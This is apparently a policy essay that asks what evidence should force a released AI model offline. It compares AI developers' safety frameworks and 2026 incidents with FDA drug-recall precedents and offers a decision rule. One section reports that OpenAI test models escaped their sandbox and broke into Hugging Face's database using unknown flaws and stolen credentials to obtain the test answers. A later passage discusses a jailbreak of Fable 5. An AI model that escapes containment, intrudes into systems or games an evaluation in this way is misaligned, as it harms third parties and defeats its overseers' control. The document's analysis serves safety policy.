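OpenAI's conditions for relaxing safeguards in response to another developer look the strictest. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the other developer has released an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, judge that relaxing its own safeguards won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change, and stay more protective than the other developer. However, OpenAI's reviewers also consider the risk from other companies' models whenever they decide whether safeguards are sufficient, and the conditions don't apply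 to those ordinary decisions. Rivals' models could therefore influence the result without any public announcement.

Google considers rivals' models as one factor when it assesses misuse. It reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. It doesn't require a public admission. Google doesn't list this factor for models that could speed up AI research, although it may still consider how well other companies protect such models from theft.

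Anthropic can also argue that its models add little to the risk that other companies' models already create. If it relies on this argument when the overall risk is high, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors'. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model is dangerous in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the total risk.

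Anthropic commits to delaying its models in two situations, both involving models past the automated-research threshold. The first is when it has a clear lead over its competitors. The second is when every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, has strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. Neither commitment applies if a rival without strong safety measures is close behind. That may well be the most likely situation, and it is also when the pressure to keep a model online is greatest.

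These clauses are mostly about whether to release a model, but a company could use the same reasoning to keep one online. It could accept that a jailbreak works, and even that a safeguard has failed, and still conclude that its framework doesn't require it to suspend the model.

### What OpenAI paused in summer 2026

OpenAI's conduct gives a better idea of what evidence is enough when the developer is convinced. In July 2026, its models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal test of their hacking ability. OpenAI (2026) named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype as the models involved. It had made them less likely to refuse hacking tasks and had switched off the classifiers that protect the public versions.

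The test environment was supposed to have no direct internet access. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied them with programs, used it to get out, and inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. They then used stolen credentials and other unknown flaws to reach Hugging Face's production database. OpenAI believes they were fixated on solving the test.

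OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it. While the flaws remained unpatched, it also imposed strict controls on its research systems, which slowed its research. Its announced measures did not include taking GPT-5.6 Sol offline, although the public had been using that model since July 9.

The evidence was much stronger than in a typical red-team finding. There was a real victim, security teams at both companies had detected the activity, and OpenAI traced it to its own models. Leaving Sol online was still defensible, because the public version had safeguards that the test version lacked. But those safeguards might not have stopped the activity, because classifiers that look for dangerous requests may not catch an agent that starts with a harmless task and then breaks into something on its own initiative.

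OpenAI acted on much weaker evidence a few weeks later. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on August 7, reports that the company concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra. It based this conclusion on experts' assessments and a few days of internal tests. OpenAI paused all internal work on the model that didn't yet meet new security requirements and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. Constantin puts the extra computing needed for the new monitoring at about 20%.

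Nobody had shown that Astra could do what the Critical threshold describes, and OpenAI called its own results preliminary. Suspicion was enough to restrict work on the model for more than three weeks before OpenAI reached a firm conclusion. On September 1, its *Path to Astra* announced that the model met the threshold.

The pause was narrower than the framework's rule for Critical models, which is to halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but when the suspicion arose, the published version still had no standard for Critical safeguards. OpenAI could reply that it hadn't yet found Astra to be Critical and was setting the new requirements as it went.

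OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the break-in and the early evidence about Astra as signs of growing risk. Neither led OpenAI to suspend a public model. Astra was unreleased, so the pause took nothing away from customers, and OpenAI could decide the pause's scope and when to end it.

The US government's position on Fable in June was similar in that it had reason to worry about a very capable model but no public proof that the worst was true. OpenAI's example supports restricting a model on that basis when the restriction is narrow and causes little disruption. It gives less support to an order that cut off every customer within hours.

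### Anthropic's decisions in November

Anthropic has also acted before the evidence was complete. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that on November 10, 2026, the company stated that it had met its automated-research threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had published its view that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

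The policy allows this because the threshold covers a doubling of the pace of progress that Anthropic either observes or expects. Allowing forecasts makes sense because faster progress can be measured only after the research that caused it. But forecasts are hard for outsiders to check. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access to Anthropic's unredacted August report and calculated from its figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, almost exactly the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking Anthropic hadn't crossed the threshold by mid-July. Anthropic has kept some of its forecasts for future models confidential, so the public can't judge the November decision.

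Meeting the threshold called for the security work, logging and testing in Anthropic's plans, but did not automatically stop anything. The company said it was still evaluating the implications. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models on November 30 so that safety and security could keep up with the pace of development. The policy's table did not require this pause, which, like OpenAI's in August, held back something customers didn't yet have.

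Developers are also starting to ask for evidence of safety before work continues. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that companies should have structured safety documentation before they continue any major reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI is still working towards full safety cases.

Safety cases could also make outside findings easier to judge after a release. If a developer's published safety case included the claim that no one could reliably jailbreak its model for help with biological weapons, a tester who did so repeatedly would disprove a specific part of the argument for keeping the model online. Google prepares safety cases for models that reach its critical levels, but its framework doesn't commit it to publishing them.

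## How drug regulators decide on a recall

AI developers' safety frameworks don't specify what evidence should force a released model offline. US drug law has had a standard for a similar decision, when to take a medicine off the market, since the 1960s. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often has to apply it while manufacturers, doctors and outside researchers still disagree about the facts.

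### Judging the hazard

In the United States a company normally recalls its own drug. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Recalls (Including Product Corrections)* (1978) calls this a voluntary act even when the FDA has asked for it. The FDA's main job is to decide how dangerous the product is. A committee of its scientists considers at least six factors:

1. whether the product has already caused illness or injury
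2. whether existing conditions could help expose people or animals to a hazard
3. which groups would be exposed, and which of them, such as children or surgical patients, face the greatest risk
4. how serious the hazard would be for those groups
5. how likely the harm is
6. what the immediate and long-term consequences would be.

Under the recall rules, regulators should support their conclusions with scientific documentation as far as possible, or state that a conclusion is somebody's opinion. A similar rule would have helped in June 2026, when the public couldn't tell whether the government's alarm about Fable 5 came from tests or from officials' judgment.

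None of the six factors concerns rival products. A dangerous pill is no less hazardous because another company sells an equally dangerous one. Rival products also don't affect a software flaw's CVSS score.

The FDA then assigns the recall to one of three classes. eCFR's *General Provisions* (2026), part of the government's online edition of its regulations, defines them roughly as follows:

- **Class I:** there is a reasonable probability that the product will cause serious harm to health or death.
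- **Class II:** the product may cause temporary or medically reversible harm, or the probability of serious harm is remote.
- **Class III:** the product isn't likely to harm anyone's health.

A drug recall's class reflects both the severity of the possible harm and its likelihood, whereas a CVSS base score measures only severity. Class II includes defects that could kill people but almost certainly won't.

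The 2021 edition of FDA's *Regulatory Procedures Manual* gives the committee two working days to evaluate a product that is still in distribution, unless it needs more information. That is not much longer than the day or so the government spent on Fable. The committee must re-evaluate the product promptly when new medical or scientific data arrive, and at least every two weeks if they keep arriving.

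A company can begin a recall before the FDA classifies it. *Thyroid medication recall upgraded to FDA's highest risk level* (Miller, 2026) describes the recall of a thyroid drug that might have been too strong. The recall began in August 2026, and the FDA raised it to Class I in September. When the company agrees to a recall, people can work out afterwards how serious the problem was. Whether they do so before or after the recall matters much more when the company objects.

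The company or the FDA considers the effects of losing the product at a separate stage, when it plans how to carry out the recall. One factor in that plan is the "continued availability of essential products". It makes sense to assess a drug's danger separately from patients' need for it, because their need doesn't make the drug safer. But patients may have to accept more risk if they have no alternative.

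The legal meaning of "recall" is also broader than the everyday one, because it includes a "correction", such as a repair or a new label, that leaves the product where it is. The nearest equivalent for an AI model is a patch. If a regulator used the word this way, Anthropic's new classifier could have counted as a recall of Fable without anyone taking the model offline.

### Requests and orders

If a company does nothing, the FDA can tell it that a product breaks the law and recommend a recall. According to the FDA's manual, evidence of the violation may come from a third party, so an outside laboratory's result can start the process.

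The next step is a formal request for a recall, which the FDA reserves for urgent situations. The agency first has to determine that the product presents a risk of illness, injury or gross consumer deception, that the company hasn't recalled it, and that the agency must act to protect the public. Its letter has to specify the violation, the class of hazard and how the company should carry out the recall. Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter to Anthropic was an order rather than a request, but the company says it contained no specifics.

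A company can refuse even a formal recall request from the FDA. Public Citizen, a consumer group quoted by the regulatory professionals' society RAPS, complained that most people would be shocked to learn that the agency can't order recalls of prescription and over-the-counter medicines. The FDA can still warn the public, or go to court to seize the product or stop its sale, which helps explain why companies usually cooperate.

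Congress has given the government stronger powers over some products, and each power has its own test:

| Power | What officials must find |
|---|---|
| Request a recall | A risk of illness, injury or gross deception, no recall by the company, and a need for the agency to act |
| Order a recall of a medical device | A reasonable probability that it would cause serious harm to health or death |
| Stop distribution of a controlled substance, such as an opioid | The same |
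| Stop distribution of a tobacco product | A reasonable probability of a defect that tobacco products on the market don't ordinarily have and that would cause serious harm or death |
| Order a recall of a batch of a biological product, such as a vaccine | An imminent or substantial hazard to public health |
| Suspend a drug's approval before a hearing | An imminent hazard to public health |

On paper, a recall request has the easiest test to meet, presumably because the company can refuse. In practice the FDA sets itself a higher standard, and according to its manual, it will generally have enough evidence for a seizure, an injunction or a formal warning letter before it makes a formal request.

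For devices and controlled substances, the legal test for a recall is worded almost the same as the definition of Class I. It requires a reasonable probability of serious harm, so neither a remote chance of death nor a high chance of a headache is enough. The law doesn't define "reasonable probability" as a percentage, so officials still have to use judgment.

The U.S. Code's *Food and Drugs* title also sets a timetable for controlled substances. The government first gives the company a chance to consult the agency, and can then order it to immediately stop distributing the drug. The company can have an informal hearing within ten days of the order. After that, officials must cancel the order, extend it until a set date or turn it into a recall. They can't order a recall if it would endanger people's health more than not recalling the drug, as it could when patients depend on the drug.

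This arrangement lets officials act before the evidence is complete but gives them only days to defend their decision. *H. R. 7980* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in March, would extend the recall powers for controlled substances to all drugs.

The tobacco test is unusual because it compares a product with its rivals. Ordinary cigarettes cause serious illness and death, so a test based only on harm would cover every brand. Congress therefore required a defect that other tobacco products don't ordinarily have. AI models present a similar difficulty, since testers have found jailbreaks in nearly all of them. A suspension rule copied from the tobacco law would apply only to a model with a dangerous weakness that its competitors lacked. It would protect developers from being punished for an industry-wide problem but do nothing to fix it.

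### Phenformin and the meaning of "imminent"

The closest thing in drug law to the order against Fable is probably the power to suspend a drug's approval before the manufacturer has had a hearing. Congress created this power in 1962. eCFR's *General Administrative Rulings and Decisions* (2026) defines an imminent hazard as a significant threat to health that officials should correct immediately and not allow to continue during a hearing. A hazard can be imminent before anyone has been injured. The FDA considers the number, type, severity and duration of the injuries it expects.

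Nobody used the power for its first 15 years. The first case was phenformin, a pill for adults with diabetes that could cause lactic acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that killed about half the people who got it. District judge Corcoran (1977), in *Forsham v. Califano*, describes the sequence of events:

- In October 1976 an FDA advisory committee unanimously recommended taking phenformin off the market.
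- On April 22, 1977 a consumer organisation, the Health Research Group, petitioned the health secretary to suspend it.
- On May 6 the FDA began the ordinary procedure for withdrawing its approval.
- On May 13 the FDA held a public hearing on the petition, at which manufacturers, medical associations and other interested parties gave evidence.
- On July 25 the secretary declared an imminent hazard and ordered general sales to end within 90 days.

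The secretary relied partly on estimates by the FDA's drug bureau. The bureau estimated that lactic acidosis occurred in 0.25 to 4 of every 1,000 users a year, which meant 4 to 60 deaths a month nationwide. Those figures imply about 370,000 users. The ordinary procedure would take another six to twelve months, and the bureau expected 10 to 700 people to die in that time.

The calculation behind "imminent" is fairly simple:

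expected harm from waiting = harm per month × months until the ordinary procedure ends

The highest estimate of the death rate was 16 times the lowest. But even the lowest meant several deaths a month, which was serious, so the secretary didn't have to know which estimate was correct. For Fable, the lowest reasonable estimate of harm was probably zero, because attackers might have gained nothing from Amazon's technique. The relevant period was also much shorter. A government team could have checked the jailbreak within days, so the decision depended on how much damage attackers were likely to do in that time.

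The secretary used five criteria for phenformin:

1. how severe the harm could be while the ordinary procedure continued
2. how likely that harm was
3. the risk to current patients if they suddenly lost the drug, given the other treatments available
4. how likely the ordinary procedure was to end in withdrawal anyway
5. whether anything else could protect the public.

The fourth is how likely the product is to be withdrawn later anyway. An early suspension does less damage if withdrawal is almost certain, because it only brings the loss forward. It is harder to justify if the manufacturer will probably win at the hearing. The government had no comparable reason to expect Fable to stay offline for good, and it let the model return after 18 days.

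Seven doctors and six patients sued to stop the order. They argued that much of the evidence was old, and that an imminent hazard had to be a crisis. Corcoran rejected both arguments. He said the FDA had worked out the size of the risk only after re-examining the data that summer, and that a substantial likelihood of serious harm while the ordinary procedure was under way was enough to count as an imminent hazard.

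The plaintiffs also argued that other drugs on sale might be just as hazardous, which resembles Anthropic's defence. Corcoran replied that this didn't make the decision arbitrary, and that the secretary could deal with phenformin first. That reasoning works better for drugs than for AI models. Patients who stopped taking phenformin were safe from it even if another drug was killing other people, whereas attackers who lose one model can use another against the same victims.

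The court asked only whether the secretary had a rational basis for the decision, and it accepted that respectable scientists disagreed, so Corcoran's ruling also doesn't establish that the estimates were right. The possible harm to the patients caused the court "the greatest concern", but it gave more weight to the deaths the FDA expected.

The secretary had considered relying on stronger warning labels, but concluded that they wouldn't reduce use quickly enough. Even so, the emergency order gave patients 90 days to change treatment, and the small number for whom the benefits still outweighed the risks could keep getting the drug through a limited programme. Anthropic had 90 minutes, by its own side's account. The difference is partly justified, because a patient who abruptly loses a diabetes drug may become ill, but the phenformin order at least came with a published estimate of the harm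 each month of delay would cause.

### Troglitazone and its replacements

Troglitazone, sold as Rezulin, reached US patients in 1997 as the first of a new class of diabetes drugs. In the trials before approval, about 1.9% of patients taking it had liver enzymes at more than three times the normal limit, a sign of liver damage, compared with 0.6% of those taking a placebo. None of the roughly 2,500 patients on the drug suffered liver failure.

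If none of 2,500 people has a particular reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 800. Reports of liver failure arrived within months of the drug's launch. By the time it left the market, the FDA had received 94 reports among about 1.9 million users, or roughly 1 in 20,000, although doctors don't report every case.

After early reports of liver damage, troglitazone left the British market in December 1997, but the FDA kept it available with stronger warnings and more frequent liver tests. The drug helped some patients who had few other options, and the tests were supposed to catch damage early. The plan was reasonable, but liver failure could develop quickly between tests, and many doctors didn't do all of them.

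The FDA approved two drugs similar to troglitazone, rosiglitazone and pioglitazone, in mid-1999. In March 2000 it compared the three and concluded that the newer two offered the same benefits without the same risk to the liver. It asked the manufacturer to withdraw troglitazone, and the manufacturer agreed.

The FDA also had more reports of liver damage by then, so the new drugs weren't the only change. But it had known about the basic hazard for more than two years, and the remaining risk became much harder to justify once patients had good substitutes. Substitutes that attackers could use in place of an AI model have the opposite effect, since they are a reason to leave the model online.

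In the same way, a developer's customers can stop needing its model. If a rival releases one that does the same legitimate work and resists jailbreaks better, the case for keeping the original model online weakens, even though that model hasn't changed. The decision to keep it online should therefore be reviewed when a good alternative appears, as well as when a new jailbreak is found.

### Rosiglitazone and the disputed heart attacks

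Rosiglitazone, one of the two drugs that made troglitazone unnecessary, soon raised safety concerns too. In May 2007 Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski, of the Cleveland Clinic, published a meta-analysis that combined the results of 42 trials. They estimated that rosiglitazone increased the odds of a heart attack by 43%.

The estimated 43% increase in heart attacks with rosiglitazone was uncertain because heart attacks were rare. The trials had nearly 28,000 patients but only 158 heart attacks, 86 among patients on rosiglitazone and 72 in the somewhat smaller comparison groups. The 95% confidence interval for the increase ran from 3% to 98%. At the average rate in those trials, a 43% increase would have meant roughly two extra heart attacks per 1,000 patients.

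The finding had some support. GlaxoSmithKline, the manufacturer, had pooled its own trials and found about a 31% increase in a broader group of heart problems, which it reported to the FDA in 2006. But the two analyses used many of the same trials, so GlaxoSmithKline's provided little independent confirmation. Similarly, the other companies that called officials about Fable in June may have been repeating what Amazon had told them.

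The main evidence on the other side was a trial called RECORD, in which 4,447 patients took either rosiglitazone with another diabetes drug or a combination of two older drugs. It found no overall increase in deaths and hospital admissions from heart disease. But GlaxoSmithKline had paid for the trial, and the patients and doctors knew who was taking which drugs. An FDA reviewer who examined some of the records thought cases had been mishandled in ways that favoured rosiglitazone.

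In July 2010, an FDA advisory panel split over what to do about the diabetes drug rosiglitazone. Of its 33 members, 12 wanted the drug off the market, 10 wanted tight restrictions, 7 wanted stronger warnings, 3 wanted no change and one abstained. That September, the FDA limited rosiglitazone largely to patients who couldn't control their diabetes with other drugs. On the same day, the European Medicines Agency, which had seen much the same evidence, recommended suspending it altogether.

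The FDA also required the manufacturer to get an independent re-examination of RECORD. A team at Duke University reassessed the deaths, heart attacks and strokes from the patients' records and reported in 2013 that its results closely matched the original ones. The estimated risk of the three outcomes together was 5% lower with rosiglitazone than with the older drugs, with a 95% confidence interval from 22% lower to 17% higher. The FDA lifted most of the restrictions that November.

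The FDA had therefore restricted the drug for three years because of a risk that it later decided the evidence didn't support. But the re-examination didn't prove Nissen and Wolski wrong. For heart attacks alone, the Duke team estimated a 13% increase, with a confidence interval from a 20% decrease to a 59% increase. That range includes both no effect and the 43% increase estimated in 2007. RECORD had too few heart attacks to settle the question.

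The restriction was defensible in 2010, since pioglitazone was available and the main evidence for rosiglitazone's safety was in doubt. But France suspended pioglitazone in 2011 over a possible link to bladder cancer. Moving patients to a substitute helps only if the substitute is safer, and regulators may know less about it.

The best part of the FDA's decision was the order to re-examine the RECORD trial. The FDA identified the disputed evidence and had people outside the company check it, which gave the agency a reason to change its mind later. A suspension of an AI model could come with a similar order. In the Fable dispute, that would have meant testing Amazon's technique on code whose flaws the weaker models couldn't find. Such a test could take days, whereas RECORD followed patients for years and its re-examination also took a long time.

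Rosiglitazone's sales, which had been about $3 billion in 2006, never recovered after regulators lifted the restrictions. Doctors had moved to other drugs. A developer whose model goes offline over a false alarm might also lose customers for good, so the length of a suspension doesn't fully measure the harm to the developer.

### Ranitidine and the overheated sample

Ranitidine, best known as Zantac, had treated heartburn since the 1980s and had a reputation for being very safe. In June 2019 Valisure, an online pharmacy that tests the drugs it sells, told the FDA it had found NDMA, a probable human carcinogen, in ranitidine. That September Valisure petitioned the FDA to have every version of the drug recalled.

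Valisure reported more than 3,000,000 nanograms of NDMA per tablet, over 31,000 times the FDA's daily limit of 96 nanograms. For a common 150 mg tablet, that would equal about 2% of the drug's weight.

The FDA objected that the test itself was making the NDMA. The method heated each sample to 130 °C, and ranitidine breaks down into NDMA when it gets hot, according to a statement quoted by MedPage Today. The same method had worked well when the agency used it to find NDMA in a group of blood pressure drugs, but it gave a false reading for ranitidine.

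The agency then tested ranitidine with a method that didn't heat it and found far less NDMA. FDA's *Laboratory Tests* still reports NDMA in every sample. According to RAPS, ranitidine from Sandoz, Aurobindo and Dr Reddy's exceeded the limit, while products from Strides Shasun and Watson didn't. The FDA asked companies to withdraw the products that failed and left the others on sale.

In January 2020 a second outside laboratory, Emery Pharma (2020), filed a petition that also raised the drug's instability. By then the important question was whether NDMA built up during storage. The early tests had measured how much was in a tablet on the day of the test, but a tablet might spend months in a warm warehouse or a bathroom cupboard. Potts reports that further FDA tests found NDMA increasing even under normal storage conditions.

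On April 1, 2020, the FDA asked manufacturers to withdraw all ranitidine immediately. Janet Woodcock, who ran the agency's drug centre, said that many of the samples had acceptable levels of the contaminant NDMA. But the FDA couldn't know how long or in what conditions a packet had been stored, so it wanted the drug off the shelves unless its quality could be assured, according to The Western Journal's *FDA Pulls All Forms of Popular Heartburn Drug Zantac from the Market* (2020).

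Valisure's figure of 3,000,000 nanograms was badly wrong, but the company was right that the drug was unstable. The FDA was right to reject the figure and to keep investigating after it found the fault in the method. It repeated the test properly and then examined what happened to the drug in ordinary use.

The Fable dispute may have ended too early in the same way. Anthropic gave good reasons to think Amazon's demonstration was trivial, but nobody has published a test of the technique on harder code.

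Valisure, a pharmacy that tests drugs, also stood to gain publicity from alarm about untested ones. This was a reason to repeat its work, but its motives no longer mattered much once the FDA had its own results.

Heartburn patients lost very little when ranitidine was withdrawn, because most could switch to one of five other medicines, including famotidine and omeprazole, in which the FDA had found no NDMA. These alternatives made it easier to withdraw ranitidine on evidence of contamination, without proof that NDMA had given anyone cancer. Potts notes that people also consume small amounts of NDMA in food and water, and that the concern was high exposure over a long time.

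The process took about nine months. That was probably acceptable for a hazard that builds up over years of use, but it would be far too slow for a jailbreak that let people carry out serious cyberattacks now.

### Where the comparison fails

The rate at which ranitidine turned into NDMA depended on heat and time, not on how many people had read Valisure's petition. A jailbreak, by contrast, may be harmless while only its finder knows about it and become dangerous within days if it is posted on a public forum. Measuring how often it works is only part of estimating the harm, because attackers decide how often to try it and what to use it for.

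The nearest equivalent in medicine is tampering. In 1982, somebody in the Chicago area killed seven people by putting cyanide in capsules of the painkiller Tylenol, and the manufacturer recalled about 31 million bottles. Under the FDA's manual, removing a product because of tampering normally counts as a "market withdrawal", which need not be permanent, instead of a recall if there is no evidence that the manufacturer or distributor was responsible. According to the manual, the danger to health may still be just as real.

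After the Tylenol deaths, the FDA required tamper-resistant packaging for many medicines. A drug company that ignored the rule couldn't have put all the blame on a poisoner. Anthropic would likewise share some responsibility for a jailbreak of Fable, because it sold the model partly on the strength of safeguards meant to keep attackers out.

Drugs and AI models also differ in who bears the risk. A patient who takes a pill normally gets both the benefit and most of the risk, and can weigh them with a doctor. A programmer who uses Fable gets the benefit, but the victim of a cyberattack carried out with it may never have heard of the model. A regulator therefore can't just require a better warning label and let users decide whether the benefit justifies the risk.

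AI models are also easier to patch than drugs. Companies can change a drug's label, dose or storage instructions, but they usually can't repair the molecule. Valisure's chief executive called ranitidine's instability its fundamental problem. Anthropic needed less than three weeks to build a new classifier and get Fable back online, and developers can sometimes block a known prompt within a day. Since a patch can remove much of the danger with less disruption than a shutdown, the evidence for taking a model offline should include a reason why a patch isn't enough. For example, a reworded jailbreak might get past it.

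A developer can stop serving a hosted model within hours and restore it just as quickly. Recalling a drug takes far longer because the manufacturer has to write to wholesalers and pharmacies, and some of the pills will stay in people's homes anyway. A short suspension is therefore less drastic than a drug recall, but users lose the model immediately and have no leftover supply to use while they find an alternative.

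The biggest difference between recalling a drug and withdrawing an AI model is the evidence available. A drug company has to test its product in trials before it can sell it, and doctors report injuries afterwards. The US government doesn't require anything comparable before a company releases an AI model. The few uplift trials have mostly been small or gone out of date within months. Attackers don't report their successes, and a victim may never learn that a model helped the attacker.

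The FDA first asks whether anyone has been hurt, but that question is much less useful for a jailbreak. If two million patients had taken a drug with no reports of liver failure, that would be good evidence that the drug is safe for the liver, but a lack of reported attacks using a three-day-old model would mean very little. For the worst dangers, such as a pandemic, the first report could come too late to act.

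Estimates of phenformin deaths differed by a factor of 16, and regulators could not establish from the 42 pooled trials or the re-examination of RECORD whether rosiglitazone causes heart attacks. Officials deciding about an AI model will usually have much worse data than drug regulators had, so they will often have to choose a response before anyone can reliably estimate the danger.

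## How sure to be, and which response to choose

Two legal ideas, often confused, help when evidence is incomplete. The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The standard of proof is how probable a claim must be before a decision-maker may act on it. In an American criminal trial, the prosecution has the burden and must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. In most civil cases, the person suing has the burden but only has to show that the claim is more likely true than not.

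In June 2026, the government and Anthropic disagreed about who had the burden of proof and how high the standard should be. In a post that Mowshowitz reproduces in *American Government Takes Down Claude*, the presidential adviser David Sacks wrote that Anthropic was responsible for patching any vulnerability in Fable 5, "big or small". That puts the burden on the developer and sets a very low standard, since almost any jailbreak shows some vulnerability. Anthropic put the burden on the government, and complained that nobody had shown it a concerning jailbreak "that led to a harmful result". Requiring one would be a very high standard, though Anthropic may not have meant to propose it as a standard. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* points out that the government had published no threshold, no technical finding and no way to contest the decision.

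The burden of proof can reasonably shift once a model is released. Before then, nobody depends on the model, so it makes sense for the developer to show that it is safe. After release, whoever wants the model offline should have to make the case. The developer may still have to do much of the testing, because it has the logs and the version without safeguards. If it won't run an obvious test or let anyone else run it, officials can fairly count the refusal against it.

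### The decision rule

A simple calculation gives the standard of proof. It needs four quantities:

- p is the probability that the finding is real and adds dangerous capability.
- H is the extra harm per day if it does, compared with the same model with its safeguards working.
- r is the share of that harm that a response prevents.
- C is what the response costs per day, mostly to honest users.

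If nobody acts, the expected harm is p × H per day. A response prevents p × r × H of it and costs C. Suspending the model is therefore better than doing nothing when

p > C / (r × H)

A suspension prevents less harm if attackers can switch to rival models, and r already includes this effect. (The letter r meant something else in the earlier formula for switching attackers.) Officials shouldn't also reduce H to account for rivals, because that would count the same fact twice.

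Suppose H is 50 and C is 5, in arbitrary units, and r is 0.8. Then p must exceed 5 / 40, or 12.5%. This is far below the civil standard of "more likely than not", because H is ten times C. But if attackers have equally good tools elsewhere and r falls to 0.1, p would have to exceed 100%, so even a finding that everyone accepts would not justify a suspension.

Beating inaction isn't enough, though, because there are other responses. Suppose p is 30%, and a patch would prevent slightly less harm than a suspension at a fifth of the cost:

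| Response | r | C | Expected harm prevented per day | Net benefit per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension | 0.8 | 5 | 12 | 7 |
| Patch | 0.7 | 1 | 10.5 | 9.5 |

The suspension is worthwhile, but the patch is better. With these figures, the patch is worth making once p exceeds about 3%, and the suspension becomes the better choice only above 80%, where the extra harm it prevents outweighs the extra 4 units of loss it causes.

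The 80% figure depends heavily on how well the patch works. If attackers can get past the patch by rewording the request, its r might be only 0.3, and suspension would be the better choice whenever p exceeded 16%. Testing the patch may therefore matter as much as testing the original finding. Anthropic hasn't said how often rewording gets past the classifier it trained to block Amazon's technique.

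A patch also takes time to build. Until it is ready, the choice is between suspending the model and milder measures such as monitoring, so suspension can be the right response for a few days but no longer be right once the patch is available.

### How much a reproduction should change the estimate

Suppose that 10% of findings like this one turn out to be real and dangerous. A second team then checks the finding, using a test that confirms 90% of the real ones but also, by mistake, 10% of the false ones. Out of 1,000 such findings:

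| | Confirmed | Not confirmed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real and dangerous | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| False or harmless | 90 | 810 | 900 |

Half of the 180 confirmed findings are real, so one successful check raises p from 10% to 50%. A failed check lowers it to about 1%. In the example above, suspension was worse than doing nothing at 10%. A p of 50% is well above the level at which suspension becomes better than doing nothing, but the patch is still the better response. A second confirmation would raise p to 90% and favour suspension if its errors were independent of those in the first. Two teams that use the same faulty grader may make the same mistake, in which case the second result adds little.

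The check has to test whatever is in doubt. Rerunning Amazon's prompts on the same code would hardly have changed p, because Anthropic already accepted that the technique worked there. A test on code that weaker models fail on would have changed p much more.

Nobody knows the exact error rates of these checks, or what share of findings are real. Officials can still use the calculation to see whether a proposed test could change their decision. If neither result would change it, they shouldn't wait for the test before responding.

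### When H is a guess

The hardest number to estimate in the rule is usually H. Few attackers report their successes, and the worst outcomes have never happened, so there is no record to estimate them from. Even a very small chance of a catastrophe can account for most of the total.

Suppose that ordinary misuse of a jailbroken model causes 5 units of harm a day, and that there is also a tiny daily chance of a catastrophe that would cost 45 million units. With C at 5 and r at 0.8 as before, the probability needed for a suspension to beat inaction changes enormously:

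| Daily chance of the catastrophe | H | p must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 9.5 | 66% |
| 1 in a million | 50 | 12.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 455 | 1.4% |

An official who wants to suspend a model can choose the last of these three rows, and a developer who objects can choose the first. Neither can prove the other wrong, because no uplift trial could produce evidence that favors one row over the others.

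Working out the answer for the lowest and highest defensible values of H can limit this. If p is 30%, the patch is better than both suspension and inaction in the first two rows, and suspension is best only in the last. The two sides then need to argue only about whether a catastrophe is as likely as the last row assumes. It might be if the request is for help with a biological weapon, but if the request is to repair some code, somebody would have to explain how the catastrophe would happen.

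Estimates of C can be just as speculative. Fortune (2026) reports Katie Moussouris's view that Fable's value to defenders outweighs any risk from attackers using Amazon's technique. In the rule's terms, she is claiming that C is greater than p × r × H. Moussouris knows the work of defenders well, but her claim includes no numbers and depends partly on her judgment that the technique was harmless.

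H also changes from day to day and can jump once somebody posts the technique online. Adding up harms and costs ignores that they fall on different people. Someone who thinks harm to bystanders should count for more can give H extra weight, but should do so openly.

### The range of responses

From mildest to most drastic, the options for a hosted model are roughly these:

| Response | What attackers lose | What honest users lose |
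|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring | Time before the developer notices them and closes their accounts | Some privacy |
| Patch | The reported technique, and perhaps variants of it | Answers to harmless requests that resemble it |
| Fallback to a weaker model | The stronger model's help with one kind of task | The same help |
| Verified users only | Access, unless they pass the checks or steal an account | Access, if they can't or won't pass the checks |
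| Suspension | All access for a time | All access for a time |
| Withdrawal | All access for good | All access for good |

Monitoring needs almost no proof because it has so few downsides. It can also improve the other estimates. Anthropic, for example, could search its stored customer data for earlier uses of a reported technique. If it found that strangers had been using the technique to attack real companies, both p and H would rise. Finding nothing would be only mildly reassuring, because an attacker's request to repair code looks much like anyone else's.

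Even Mowshowitz's newsletter contains two views of patching. In the days after the shutdown, Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic could easily block any one exploit, and should do so even if the fix was expensive and pointless, because a slightly worse Fable was much better than none. A week into the suspension, in *AI #173*, Mowshowitz was more pessimistic about Amazon's technique in particular. To stop people using it to get around the classifiers, Anthropic would have to either stop blocking similar requests or remove much of Fable's ability to code. These views are compatible, since blocking one wording is much easier than blocking the whole idea, but they imply very different values of r for the patch.

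A patch can become less disruptive over time. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update led Fable to hand about 85% fewer biology-related requests to a weaker model. That update concerned biology, not the classifier that Anthropic built for Amazon's technique, but it suggests that a developer can start with a crude, overcautious patch and refine it later. Releasing such a patch quickly is often better than waiting weeks for a precise one.

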